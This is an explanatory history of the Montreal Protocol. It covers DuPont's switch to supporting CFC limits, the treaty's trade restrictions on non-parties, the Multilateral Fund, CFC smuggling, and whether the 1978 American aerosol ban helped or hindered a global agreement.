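European companies feared that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in CFC substitutes. DuPont had opposed further controls for years, then asked for limits while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole. If it was ahead on substitutes, DuPont could use a treaty to win customers who could no longer buy European CFCs.

European producers also had more to lose because they still depended heavily on sprays, and their spray customers could switch to cheap hydrocarbons instead of buying expensive new chemicals from CFC companies. In January 1987 the European producers reluctantly accepted the idea of a limit on world production, provided it allowed some growth.

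DuPont probably had not made a breakthrough on CFC substitutes, though some believed it had. It had just restarted its research, and in 1989 it expected to bring HFC-134a to market only several months before the British company ICI. Its advantage was more likely its size and research experience than a finished product.

### The Ozone Trends Panel and the phase-out

Soon after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, research flights over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone there. Early in 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its 1975 pledge to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. On 4 March Heckert replied for the company that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

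Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel released a summary of its findings. NASA had organised the panel, which drew on more than 100 scientists from 12 countries, according to NASA's *Present state of knowledge of the upper atmosphere 1988* (1988). McFarland was its only member from industry. The panel found that ozone over parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3% since 1969, with losses of up to 6% in winter. This was more than the models had predicted, and it was happening over heavily populated areas.

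The panel also dealt with an old problem in the satellite record. The instruments had deteriorated in orbit, so their readings alone could not give a reliable trend. Scientists corrected them against ground measurements and found that ozone fell by about 2% to 3% over most of the globe outside the polar regions between October 1978 and October 1985. According to the text published by NOAA, solar activity also declined over roughly the same period. Some of the measured fall could therefore have been natural.

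On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs. Its own analysis showed that the Montreal limits would let the rate of ozone destruction more than double over the next century. The company set no end date but hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Large customers worried about servicing existing equipment.

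DuPont said it was following the science. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. Heckert's letter supports part of this account, because a company planning to announce a phase-out would hardly have put its opposition to large reductions in writing less than three weeks earlier. The panel's findings almost certainly affected the timing of the decision.

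The findings only partly explain DuPont's decision. Falkner points out that they did not conclusively prove the CFC theory or require a particular policy, and most industries that used CFCs continued to defend the existing treaty limits. DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986, and its managers knew that the panel's report would bring stricter regulation. A DuPont vice-president also warned that competitors might announce their withdrawal first, and wanted the company to get the credit. CFC sales were worth $600 million a year but were only about 2% of DuPont's total sales, which made a quick decision easier.

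### Whether regulation or technology came first

DeSombre argues that usable substitutes came after regulation. DuPont's spending fits this view. The company committed more than $30 million to research on alternatives in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) also finds that the protocol increased research on alternatives. An earlier version of the paper compares CFC substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After governments signed the protocol, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. This makes a general boom in chemical research an unlikely explanation. It is harder to separate the protocol's effect from the effects of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation, which gave companies reasons to study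 the same molecules at about the same time.

Pielke sees regulation and technology advancing together. In this account, early work on substitutes made limits easier to accept, and the prospect of limits encouraged more work. This fits the years after 1986, when DuPont's five-year estimate helped the case for a treaty and the treaty then justified spending on new products. It is less convincing for the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation faded and DuPont stopped its research. Companies then had little reason to develop the substitute molecules, even though they already existed.

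The expiry of DuPont's CFC patents is another common explanation for its change of sides, but it probably came too early to have caused it. Greenpeace quotes UNEP's Tolba as saying in 1990 that industry backed the protocol because patents no longer protected CFCs, while the new compounds would be more profitable. But companies had sold CFC-12 since 1931 and CFC-11 since 1932. American patents then lasted 17 years, so those on the original compounds must have expired decades before 1986. By the 1970s DuPont had five American competitors. Its officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had played no part. They might have said this even if it were untrue, but the dates support them. New patents are a more plausible motive, since DuPont had filed 20 for HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989.

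### What DuPont did not foresee

CFC-113, the cleaning solvent, was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. DuPont expected electronics firms to wait for it to develop a replacement, but many switched to water-based cleaning or changed their manufacturing so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a partner, Petroferm, announced a solvent made from natural ingredients. World consumption of CFC-113 fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992.

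Falkner suggests that these firms moved so quickly because the solvent was a tiny part of their costs and did not end up in the finished product. They were also used to changing their production methods and did not depend on close relationships with chemical companies. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners did have such relationships, and mostly waited for the chemical industry's substitutes.

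DuPont and its competitors lost some customers even in refrigeration. In 1992 Greenpeace arranged for a struggling East German manufacturer, DKK Scharfenstein, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German market for household refrigerators. American safety rules effectively kept them out of the United States, and larger commercial systems continued to use HCFCs and HFCs.

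Governments also restricted some of the replacements. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone but still contain chlorine. It warned Congress that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in HCFCs. Congress limited them anyway in 1990, including an eventual ban on HCFC-22. Congress's tax on CFCs also took some of the extra revenue that DuPont might have earned as they became scarce.

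HFCs avoided the ozone problem but are powerful greenhouse gases. Some car industry executives already worried about this while their companies were adopting HFC-134a. In 2010 the EPA began offering credits to carmakers that chose refrigerants with a smaller effect on the climate.

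## Trade restrictions on non-parties and the growth of membership, 1987–2009

DuPont backed an international limit partly because it would bind its competitors too. It would do so only if their governments joined, and most countries did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Producers in countries that stayed out could have expanded their factories and supplied the customers that producers in member countries turned away. To prevent this, Article 4 of the protocol restricted members' trade with non-parties, the states that had not joined. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. It is hard to say how much Article 4 contributed, because members also offered developing countries money and later deadlines.

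### What Article 4 required

The 1987 text, UNEP's *Article 4*, counted most of its deadlines from the day the protocol took effect, 1 January 1989. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) records what members then did about the original CFCs and halons:

| Trade with non-parties | Requirement in 1987 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of the chemicals | Ban within one year | Banned from January 1990 |
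| Exports of the chemicals | Ban for Article 5 countries only, from January 1993 | Banned for all members from January 1993 |
| Imports of products containing them | List within three years; ban within a year of the list taking effect | List took effect in May 1992; ban due within a year |
| Imports of products made with them | Decide within five years whether a ban is feasible | Judged not feasible in 1993 |

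Members also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties, and they could not give new subsidies, aid or credit for exports that would help a non-party make CFCs. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing alternatives was exempt.

Under the original rules, developing countries with low CFC use, the Article 5 countries, had to stop exporting to non-parties in 1993. Industrial countries could continue, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption, according to the treaty text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). For example, a country that made 120 tonnes, imported 5 and exported 25 would normally have a consumption of 100 tonnes. If 10 tonnes of its exports went to non-parties, its consumption would count as 110 tonnes, and its own users would have to give up 10 tonnes to stay within the same limit.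 The OECD says the rule was meant to make exporters persuade their customers to join the treaty.

The list of products containing CFCs or halons had six groups: vehicle air conditioners, other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers, which are ingredients for plastic foam. A non-party that exported refrigerators therefore risked losing its foreign customers even if it made all its own CFCs.

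A country could avoid the import bans without joining the treaty if it submitted data and a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and trade rules. The bans therefore penalized countries for ignoring the limits rather than for declining to sign.

The restriction on products made with CFCs proved impractical. In 1993 manufacturers still used CFCs to make a huge range of goods, from electronics to flash-frozen food. The treaty's technical panel reported that laboratories could detect traces of the chemicals in some products, at great expense, but none in others, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. It concluded that the cost of testing would greatly outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer. The parties agreed in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to review the question regularly.

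### The 1990 changes and world trade law

At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties removed the special treatment of industrial exporters. The amended text, UNEP's *Article 4*, required every party to ban exports of the original CFCs and halons to non-parties from January 1993. This mattered most to countries that bought their CFCs abroad. Under the 1987 rules they could have stayed outside the treaty and kept importing from Europe or the United States, but now they would lose those supplies. The amended text also extended the exemption for complying non-parties to cover exports.

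The London amendment added more chemicals to the treaty, including the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Parties had to stop trading these chemicals with non-parties in August 1993. A country that had joined the original protocol still counted as a non-party for each added chemical until it accepted the limits on it, so every amendment created a new group of non-parties.

These bans were hard to reconcile with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Article I of GATT requires members to treat like products from all other members equally, and Article XI prohibits most import and export bans. A country that accepted CFC-12 from a party but refused identical CFC-12 from a non-party could seem to break both rules.

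The defence of the trade restrictions under GATT would have rested on Article XX, which allows exceptions for certain measures, including those necessary to protect human life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily. The exemption for complying non-parties helps this defence because it ties the restriction to what a country does about CFCs. A ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them would have been harder to defend. A circuit board washed in CFC-113 is physically the same as one washed in water, and it was doubtful whether GATT let governments treat identical goods differently because of how they were made.

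By 1997, nobody had challenged the restrictions in a formal trade dispute. The OECD attributes this to politics, since the protocol then had 163 parties, more than the World Trade Organization had members, and a complaint would have meant attacking a widely accepted treaty. The lack of a challenge is therefore weak evidence that the restrictions were legal.

### How trade restrictions can change the decision to join

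The economist Scott Barrett argues that restrictions like these can make a government's best choice depend on how many other countries have already joined. Without them, each country does better by staying outside, however many others join, because it benefits from the protection of the ozone layer anyway.

Suppose joining costs a country 10, after subtracting the small benefit it gets from its own cuts. Staying outside costs it 0.5 in lost trade for every member. With n members, joining pays if

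0.5 × n > 10, or n > 20.

| Members | Cost of joining | Cost of staying outside | Better choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | Stay outside |
| 15 | 10 | 7.5 | Stay outside |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| 25 | 10 | 12.5 | Join |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | Join |

There are two stable outcomes. A treaty with five members tends to collapse, because each of them could save 10 by leaving and lose only 2 in trade with the other four. With 25 members, the treaty tends to grow, and each new member makes staying outside more expensive for the countries that haven't joined. The OECD calls this effect an "accelerator factor".

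The difficulty is getting past 20 members. A government that joins early might end up as one of five, giving up 10 to avoid a loss of 2. A minimum number of ratifications removes that risk. If the obligations begin only when 25 countries have ratified, an early ratifier gives up nothing if the others hold back, and joining is already the better choice by the time it has to comply.

To take effect, the Montreal Protocol had to be ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. The share mattered more than the number of countries, because members with two-thirds of consumption could shut an exporter outside the treaty out of most of the world market, while 11 small countries could have done little to it. The protocol met the condition in time to take effect on the earliest date it allowed. Nobody knew how much of the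 market members had to cover before staying out became worse than joining, and the level must have differed from country to country.

Non-parties also had to believe that members would carry out their threat to ban imports. A ban hurts the country that imposes it, because its buyers lose a supplier. But Barrett argues that members gain from a ban too, if production would otherwise move to non-parties and undo the members' own cuts. Members gave up little CFC supply, because most of the big producers were joining. Companies facing limits at home had good reason to want protection from competitors that faced none.

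The parties decided against testing electronics for solvents that had already evaporated in the factory. By then the main producers had joined, and there was little left to gain from restricting trade. The parties gave up on listing products that contained the newer chemicals partly for the same reason.

### Who joined and when

Developing countries were slow to join. Apart from Mexico, very few did so before the London meeting, although the ban on importing CFCs from non-parties had already begun. Membership then grew quickly. The OECD gives the number of ratifications in September 1997 and DeSombre the number two years later. WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* gives the years in which ratification became universal:

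| Agreement | September 1997 | September 1999 | Universal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | 166 | 171 | 2009 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 163 | 170 | 2009 |
| London amendment, 1990 | 116 | 136 | 2014 |
| Copenhagen amendment, 1992 | 72 | 99 | 2014 |
| Montreal amendment, 1997 | – | 24 | 2014 |

In 1997 only 24 countries were still outside the protocol, with about 120 million people between them. None made or used much CFC, and most were newly formed or at war. The growth in membership from 1997 to 2009 therefore added little to the protection of the ozone layer.

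The amendments give less support to the theory that trade restrictions made countries join. In 1997, 47 parties to the protocol had still not ratified the London amendment, four years after other countries had to stop trading the newly listed chemicals with them. The threat of losing this trade did not make them ratify quickly, perhaps because they used too little of these chemicals to care or because their legislatures were slow.

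South Korea is the best case for Barrett's theory. It made 36% of the controlled chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% a year later, and could probably have become self-sufficient, so losing imports was not much of a threat. Early estimates of the cost of adapting were also far above the aid it could expect. But Article 4 threatened American and European market access for its electronics exports, which were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and South Korea joined the Protocol in 1992.

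Article 4 threatened most of those exports through a possible ban on products made with CFCs, but the parties abandoned the idea the following year. South Korea may have joined partly because of a penalty that members were never able to impose. It could not have known that the ban would be dropped, and with so much at stake, even a modest chance of one was worth avoiding. It also had other reasons to join. As a developing country under Article 5, it got ten extra years to comply, and the multinational companies that made and used CFCs were saying plainly that they would stop.

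China and India, by contrast, made clear that they would not join without adequate financial help. Their bargaining strength came from how much their CFC use could grow, since they had nearly 40% of the world's people and most of their households did not yet own a refrigerator. In 1986 India used only 2,390 tonnes of CFCs and halons, weighted by ozone damage, and China used 46,600, compared with 343,000 in the European Community.

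A country with a large home market loses less when others refuse to trade with it. If each member's refusal costs such a country 0.1 in the example, instead of 0.5, joining is worthwhile only once there are more than 100 members. A payment covering 8 of the 10 it costs to join would lower that threshold to 20.

### The Multilateral Fund and the later deadlines

At the London meeting, the parties agreed to make that kind of payment through the Multilateral Fund. It covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance for Article 5 countries, such as the extra expense of converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. Industrial countries pay into it according to the scale used for their United Nations contributions. Its executive committee has seven members from each group, and if they cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority in both groups.

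Donors set the first budget at $160 million for 1991–93, with another $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. They then agreed on $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. The total of $1.29 billion over nine years averaged about $143 million a year, less than a third of what American companies earned from selling CFCs in 1987. By 1997 the World Bank, which handled about half the money, had projects worth $250 million that would eliminate more than 50,000 weighted tonnes of annual use, at about $5 a kilogram.

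The Fund was slow to pay out, especially at first. The executive committee rejected all the work programmes that the agencies submitted to its third meeting, calling them confusing and overlapping. DeSombre notes that much of the money bought equipment, chemicals and expertise from companies in industrial countries, which also gave donors a commercial interest in the Fund.

Later deadlines also lowered the cost of joining. At an interest rate of 5%, a cost of 10 due in ten years equals about 6 today, which would move the tipping point in the first example from 20 members to 12. But a country could also take the extra years and then refuse to make the cuts. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis of the protocol, calls the grace period a cause of instability, and in 2000 DeSombre still thought it an open question whether the large developing countries would phase out CFCs. Article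 4 gave them a reason to stay, because with 170 members, leaving would cost a country in the first example about 85 in lost trade and save it at most 10.

The rush to join after 1990 could have been for the money or to beat a 1993 deadline, because at the same meeting the parties created the Fund and decided to cut off CFC exports to all non-parties from 1993. Few developing countries joined until the Fund existed, which seems to suggest that the money brought them in. But before the export ban, a developing country that imported its CFCs and sold few refrigerators abroad also had little to fear from Article 4.

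The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the Fund from that of the trade restrictions. It suggests a plausible sequence in which China and India joined because of the Fund, and the trade restrictions then made joining the best choice for almost every other country. China, India and South Korea fit this account. Mexico joined before the Fund existed, so money was not always necessary.

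Statistical research has not settled the matter. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, found that countries ratified the protocol's amendments sooner once they had signed regional trade agreements, particularly agreements with clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals. Agreements without such clauses also had an effect, which suggests that governments did not want to put new trade at risk. These results support the general idea that trade encourages ratification, but they do not compare Article 4 with the Fund, and the first agreements with ozone clauses took effect in 1994, after South Korea had joined.

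*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) uses ratification dates to estimate whether each new member sped up or slowed down ratification by other countries. This question is closer to Barrett's argument, which predicts that new members encourage others to join. Even if the dates showed that pattern, it would not prove that trade restrictions were the cause, since governments may also copy their neighbours or join because they expect CFCs to become obsolete. No study appears to separate the effect of Article 4's trade restrictions from that of the Multilateral Fund.

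### Smuggling and hidden production

Developing countries that joined did not have to cut their CFC use immediately. Between 1986 and 1994, India's use of CFCs and halons nearly tripled and China's nearly doubled, to 90,900 weighted tonnes, more than twice the European Union's. Both countries had joined by 1994, and this growth was legal because Article 5 countries did not have to freeze their consumption until 1999.

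Illegal trade was a bigger problem in the industrial countries, which had to stop nearly all CFC production by the end of 1995. The OECD cites an estimate of 20,000 tonnes smuggled each year. DeSombre reports industry estimates that the black market accounted for up to 20% of the CFCs in use. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value of goods smuggled.

Most of the demand for smuggled CFCs came from drivers. Converting a car's air conditioner to a new coolant cost $200 to $800, and the American tax on CFCs made legal refills expensive. A garage could make up to $2,000 on one smuggled canister and still undercut its competitors. Smugglers could easily find supplies because developing countries were still allowed to make CFCs and Russia had missed its deadline to stop. They labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which were legal, or declared that a shipment was only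 passing through the United States and then sold it there. DeSombre expected the trade to shrink as drivers scrapped their old cars.

Article 4 penalised countries for staying outside the protocol but did nothing about members that broke the rules. The protocol dealt with rule-breaking members mainly by offering help. A committee representing ten parties looked for an "amicable solution", and when Russia, Latvia and Lithuania fell behind, the 1997 meeting recommended that international aid for them be considered favourably. The same meeting agreed to require licences for all imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, but it rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to set up a licensing system. Members also had to report their own production and consumption, but by August 1997 only 113 of 161 countries had sent in their figures for 1995.

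The most serious known violation came to light in 2018, eight years after developing countries were supposed to have stopped making CFCs. According to *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024), scientists measuring the atmosphere found that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Further measurements pointed to east Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, traced the gas to illegal production and use in China's polyurethane foam industry.

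Later estimates of the unexpected emissions from 2012 to 2019 range from 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes. The upper figure is more than half of all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the reporting companies made in 1986. An unknown additional amount, perhaps much larger, is still trapped in foam and will leak out over time. China responded with a nationwide crackdown on the illegal production, none of which the treaty's reporting system had detected. By 2019, total CFC-11 emissions had fallen from about 67,000 tonnes a year to about 45,000, which suggests that most of the illegal production had stopped.

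## Whether the 1978 aerosol ban helped or hindered a global agreement

Nine years passed between the American ban on CFC sprays and the Montreal Protocol. Some scholars think the ban helped move American industry towards supporting a treaty. Others attribute the treaty mainly to events after 1984, and parts of the negotiating record suggest that the ban hindered agreement. There is only one ozone treaty to study, so comparing cases can't settle the question, but the dates and the positions governments took rule out some of the stronger claims.

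### The case that it helped

DeSombre argues that early American regulation influenced industry in two ways. Companies saw that they would lose CFCs for certain uses, so they started developing substitutes. Because still stricter American rules were possible, producers also came to want the same limits on their foreign competitors. Hammitt also thinks American industry backed international controls partly because it feared new domestic ones. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, dated industry's change of position to about three months before formal talks began, when a coalition of some 500 producers and users endorsed international regulation (cited in Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, 2003).

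DeSombre's first argument is only partly convincing. DuPont did search for substitutes in the late 1970s, but sprays hardly needed new chemicals, because can-fillers could switch to propane, butane or a pump. Research on new refrigerants makes more sense as a response to what companies feared would follow the ban, and DuPont stopped it once that fear had passed.

Kelsey (2014), in *The Green Spiral*, explains why such research did little to change the industry's politics. She argues that a first round of regulation can lead companies to invest in alternatives, which gives them a reason to support stricter rules. Research is a weak form of commitment because companies expect some of it to fail. A factory for making substitutes is a stronger commitment because it is profitable only if regulation creates customers. In the ozone case, Kelsey dates this process from the Montreal Protocol, not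 1978. No CFC producer appears to have built such a factory because of the aerosol ban. The companies that gained from the ban, such as suppliers of hydrocarbon gas, had no stake in whether CFCs in refrigerators were regulated.

DeSombre's second argument is stronger, but the link to the aerosol ban is indirect. The domestic threat that worried companies in 1986 came largely from the NRDC's lawsuit, which relied on the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 and the EPA's 1980 notice. Congress passed the amendments before the ban. Pielke gives much of the credit for their wording to Radford Byerly, a congressional staff member, and says the wording made regulation the default even while the science was uncertain. The ban contributed through the 1980 notice, which the EPA had planned as a second phase of its aerosol rules.

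Pielke, drawing on his work with the political scientist Michele Betsill, also sees value in starting with the easy cases. Restricting nonessential uses made sense however the science turned out, so policy could proceed while scientists argued. Regulation then spurred the development of substitutes, and substitutes made further regulation easier. But between 1981 and 1986 the United States added no major controls and DuPont did no research on substitutes, so the early steps were not enough to keep the process going.

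The ban also gave American negotiators standing to ask Europeans to do what Americans had already done. There is little sign that this persuaded anyone. The European Community knew from its own factories that companies could replace CFCs in many sprays, but it still refused a ban. According to Benedick, the two sides disagreed over almost every issue at every stage of the negotiations that led to the Montreal Protocol.

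### The case that it hindered

The main charge against the ban is that it let the United States propose a treaty that would cost it almost nothing. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, in *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, offer a way to think about this. They classify countries by how much harm a problem does them and how much it would cost them to reduce it:

| | Cutting is cheap | Cutting is expensive |
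|---|---|---|
| Country is vulnerable | Pusher | Intermediate |
| Country is less vulnerable | Bystander | Dragger |

An early ban on sprays can lower or raise what a later treaty costs a country, depending on what the treaty requires. If the treaty limits only sprays, a country that has already banned them has almost nothing left to pay and good reason to push for it. If the treaty requires equal percentage cuts in all uses, the same country pays more because it has already made its cheapest cuts. On this reasoning, the ban made the United States an advocate of a treaty limiting only sprays, which was the kind the European Community was most likely to refuse.

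The scheme is only a rough guide. It classes West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both pressed for deep cuts in 1987.

The dates also show that the ban did not confine American proposals to sprays. In April 1980, two years after the ban, American officials told other governments that they would propose freezing all CFC production. The United States joined the campaign for an aerosol treaty after the Reagan administration had let that proposal lapse. Because of the ban, a limit on sprays was then the only serious measure it could support abroad without adopting new rules at home. In November 1986 the government changed its position again and sought cuts of up to 95% in all uses. The change of administration explains better than the ban why the United States had settled for a limit on sprays.

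On Hammitt's point about cheap cuts, the early ban probably did leave Americans with a harder task. CFC prices under the protocol appear to have been lower in Europe than in the United States, which could mean that Europeans found further cuts easier, although stricter direct controls on CFC use could also have lowered demand and prices there. But the United States accepted the harder task, and Europe's unused cheap cuts made a deal easier. In 1979 sprays accounted for 62% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold within the Community, so European governments could agree to halve consumption knowing where much of the reduction would come from.

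Maxwell and Briscoe observe that the public lost interest after the ban, which may also have hindered an agreement. Pielke doubts that public opinion mattered much. In a poll taken in December 1987 and January 1988, after the United States had signed the protocol, Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half expressed serious concern. If a government could sign without strong public pressure, a lack of public interest in 1980 need not have prevented an agreement. The poll is less informative about pressure from environmental groups, which could sue the EPA whether or not most voters were paying attention.

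The ban also seems unlikely to have blocked a treaty by moving production abroad. American producers lost sales, but CFC use in foreign sprays did not rise to make up for the loss. The ban gave American companies a reason to want common rules, because they lost market share at home while Europeans kept selling CFCs for sprays.

### The ozone hole and other causes

A third view is that the ban mattered little compared with the discovery of the ozone hole. Peter Morrisette's *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* divides the history into a domestic stage in the 1970s, which included the aerosol ban, and an international stage in the 1980s. Morrisette attributes the protocol to the rise of ozone as an international issue, better science, the availability of substitutes, and public concern over skin cancer and the hole.

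Formal talks had begun in 1982, and governments signed the Vienna Convention two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. Kelsey therefore goes too far in saying that the hole, together with advancing science, revived serious concern and started the negotiations. But every major concession on limits came after the discovery.

Comparing countries helps to separate the influence of early bans from that of the ozone hole. West Germany and the Netherlands had not banned CFC sprays, yet by February 1987 both wanted deep cuts, so a government could support a strong treaty without an early ban. Kelsey attributes West Germany's change of position in 1986 to the influence of green politics, and calls it possibly the only major shift in the negotiations that did not clearly follow industry's interests. Britain was still resisting deep cuts even though its own scientists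 had found the ozone hole, so the discovery was not enough on its own to change a government's position.

DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, emphasises economic arguments, which he thinks played a significant role in the Reagan administration's decision to lead the international effort. The White House estimates of lives saved did not depend on the aerosol ban or the ozone hole.

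### Studies of voluntary cuts

Researchers have also studied whether the treaty made any difference. If countries would have cut CFCs anyway, it matters much less whether the ban helped bring the treaty about.

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, examined the cuts that countries made in the late 1980s. They tested whether each government chose its own cut while taking everyone else's as given, which economists call Nash behaviour. In the simplest version of the theory, all governments have the same tastes and benefit equally from the total reduction. Every government that makes cuts then ends up with the same amount, w*, to spend on other things. If country i has income wᵢ and each tonne it cuts costs p, its cut is

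qᵢ = (wᵢ − w*) ÷ p.

A country with an income below w* cuts nothing. Above that level, cuts rise in a straight line with income.

Murdoch and Sandler found nearly that pattern after allowing for differences in taste, and a straight line once they removed possible outliers. Political and civil freedom also made a significant difference, and latitude made a marginal one. Sandler and Murdoch had concluded in an earlier paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (1994), that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

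Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, challenged the data because many of the emission figures were estimates that filled gaps in the record, and they showed larger cuts than countries had reported to UNEP. The method of filling the gaps also appeared to create a false link between income and emission cuts. For example, if a statistician estimates a country's missing emissions from the size of its economy, richer countries will seem to have cut more, whatever they did. When Wagner repeated the analysis with UNEP's figures, he rejected a positive straight-line relationship.

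Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that they had used the data available at the time, which was the only information governments could respond to. They added that UNEP's figures could mislead because large producers were likely to have stockpiled CFCs before converting their factories. The point about stockpiling is reasonable, but the point about available data is less convincing, because a government with a CFC industry could learn more about its own use from its companies than from an outside estimate. The 1997 result is therefore too fragile to show that the treaty was symbolic.

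Even a sound result would not have shown that the cuts were independent of the treaty, because by the late 1980s companies knew that limits were coming and could prepare for them. DeSombre makes a similar point about countries that met their targets early. Citing Edward Parson, who studied the ozone agreements, she acknowledges that the targets might have been undemanding or that something else might have caused the cuts. But she thinks industry would not have changed so thoroughly without international regulation. In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation between countries. They too reject the idea that the treaty changed nothing.

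### Whether one country's action affected others

Auffhammer and colleagues come closer to testing how countries responded to each other. They used annual production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 from 1958 to 1987, with the United States as one player and the other reporting producers, mainly in Europe and Japan, as the second. In simplified form, their equation for the United States is

US output = a + (b + c)R + d × oil price + e × US GDP.

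R is the rest of the world's output. The term b measures how American output responded to it up to 1974, and c measures how that response changed, with one value for 1975–82 and another for 1983–87. A matching equation describes the rest of the world.

A response is positive if one side produced less when the other did, and negative if it produced more as the other cut back, as would happen if foreign factories filled the gap left by an American ban. The response of foreign producers in 1975–82 is therefore the figure most directly relevant to the ban.

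But Auffhammer and colleagues designed the study to test whether producers raised output before the treaty to secure a higher baseline. They found evidence that the two sides behaved strategically, though in different ways, and that this increased world production. If so, the prospect of a treaty temporarily made the problem worse.

The evidence is limited because the last period covers only five years, which were also years of recovery from a recession. Negotiators did not settle on 1986 as the baseline until late in the talks, and the Toronto Group had proposed measuring most cuts from each country's year of highest use. Even a clear positive response in 1975–82 would not prove that other countries had copied the United States, because the warning from Molina and Rowland reached all of them at about the same time and could have lowered production everywhere.

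In *Why cooperate*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) used a statistical model of yes-or-no choices to test whether countries' decisions to ratify the protocol depended on one another. They rejected free riding as an explanation. Their result concerns countries deciding whether to join an existing treaty. No study appears to test whether the American aerosol ban led other governments to adopt their own bans.

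### If nobody had banned sprays

Whether the bans helped or hindered a global agreement depends on what we imagine would have prevented them. If governments had cared too little about ozone to give up CFC hairspray, they are very unlikely to have sought a treaty either. A more useful comparison is with governments that were just as worried but did not act. For example, American courts might have struck down the 1978 rules for lack of proof, and Canada, Sweden and Norway might then have decided to wait.

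Without the ban, companies would probably have kept switching to cheaper propellants, but more slowly. American sprays would have used at most about another million tonnes of CFCs by the end of 1986. The reporting companies had made roughly 15 million tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by then, so the total would have been at most about 7% higher. The ozone hole would have appeared at about the same time.

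The talks before 1985 would have changed more. With CFCs still in many American sprays, the United States would have had less reason to propose a worldwide aerosol ban, and the Nordic countries would have had less support. Governments might still have signed a convention without limits on CFCs, since that was all they could agree on even with the ban.

Without the 1978 ban, a 50% cut would have been easier for the United States in 1987 because some of it could have come from sprays. The legal pressure to act might have been weaker if the EPA had never written its 1980 notice. But the Clean Air Act would still have required the agency to regulate serious threats to the stratosphere, and the NRDC could have sued over sprays as well as other uses. A treaty with real limits by about 1990 still seems likely, though the United States might not have led the effort.

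### If the United States had banned every use in 1980

In the opposite case, the United States would have gone well beyond the freeze the EPA proposed in 1980. Sunstein (2019) argues that unilateral action on ozone was worthwhile for some countries, including the United States. A rough calculation from 1987 White House figures supports him. Officials estimated that the benefits of an international freeze and 20% cut would be about 100 times the cost. The United States accounted for 27% of world use, so the same measures taken only at home might have produced roughly 27% of the benefits, or 27 times the cost. This assumes that benefits rise in proportion to the emissions avoided and that other countries would not have used more CFCs in response.

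Banning every use of CFCs would have cost far more per tonne than banning aerosol sprays alone. In 1980 companies had no ready replacement for CFCs in most refrigerators or in car air conditioners, so an immediate ban would have left owners unable to refill them. A ban on every use would realistically have had to be phased in over several years.

Such a phase-out might have produced substitutes sooner, perhaps by about 1985 if DuPont's later estimate of five years is right. American producers would then have had new factories and a strong reason to want a treaty that created foreign customers, much as Kelsey's theory predicts.

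A complete American ban would have had a limited direct effect on ozone. Scaling up the EPA's 1980 estimate for a 70% cut proportionally suggests that the ban would have lowered the eventual ozone loss only from 32% to about 23% if other countries did nothing. Growth in foreign production could also have replaced the lost American output fairly quickly. Without the roughly 250,000 tonnes made in the United States, reported world output in 1980 would have been about 494,000 tonnes. At 5% growth a year, it would have returned to its actual 1980 level in a little over eight years.

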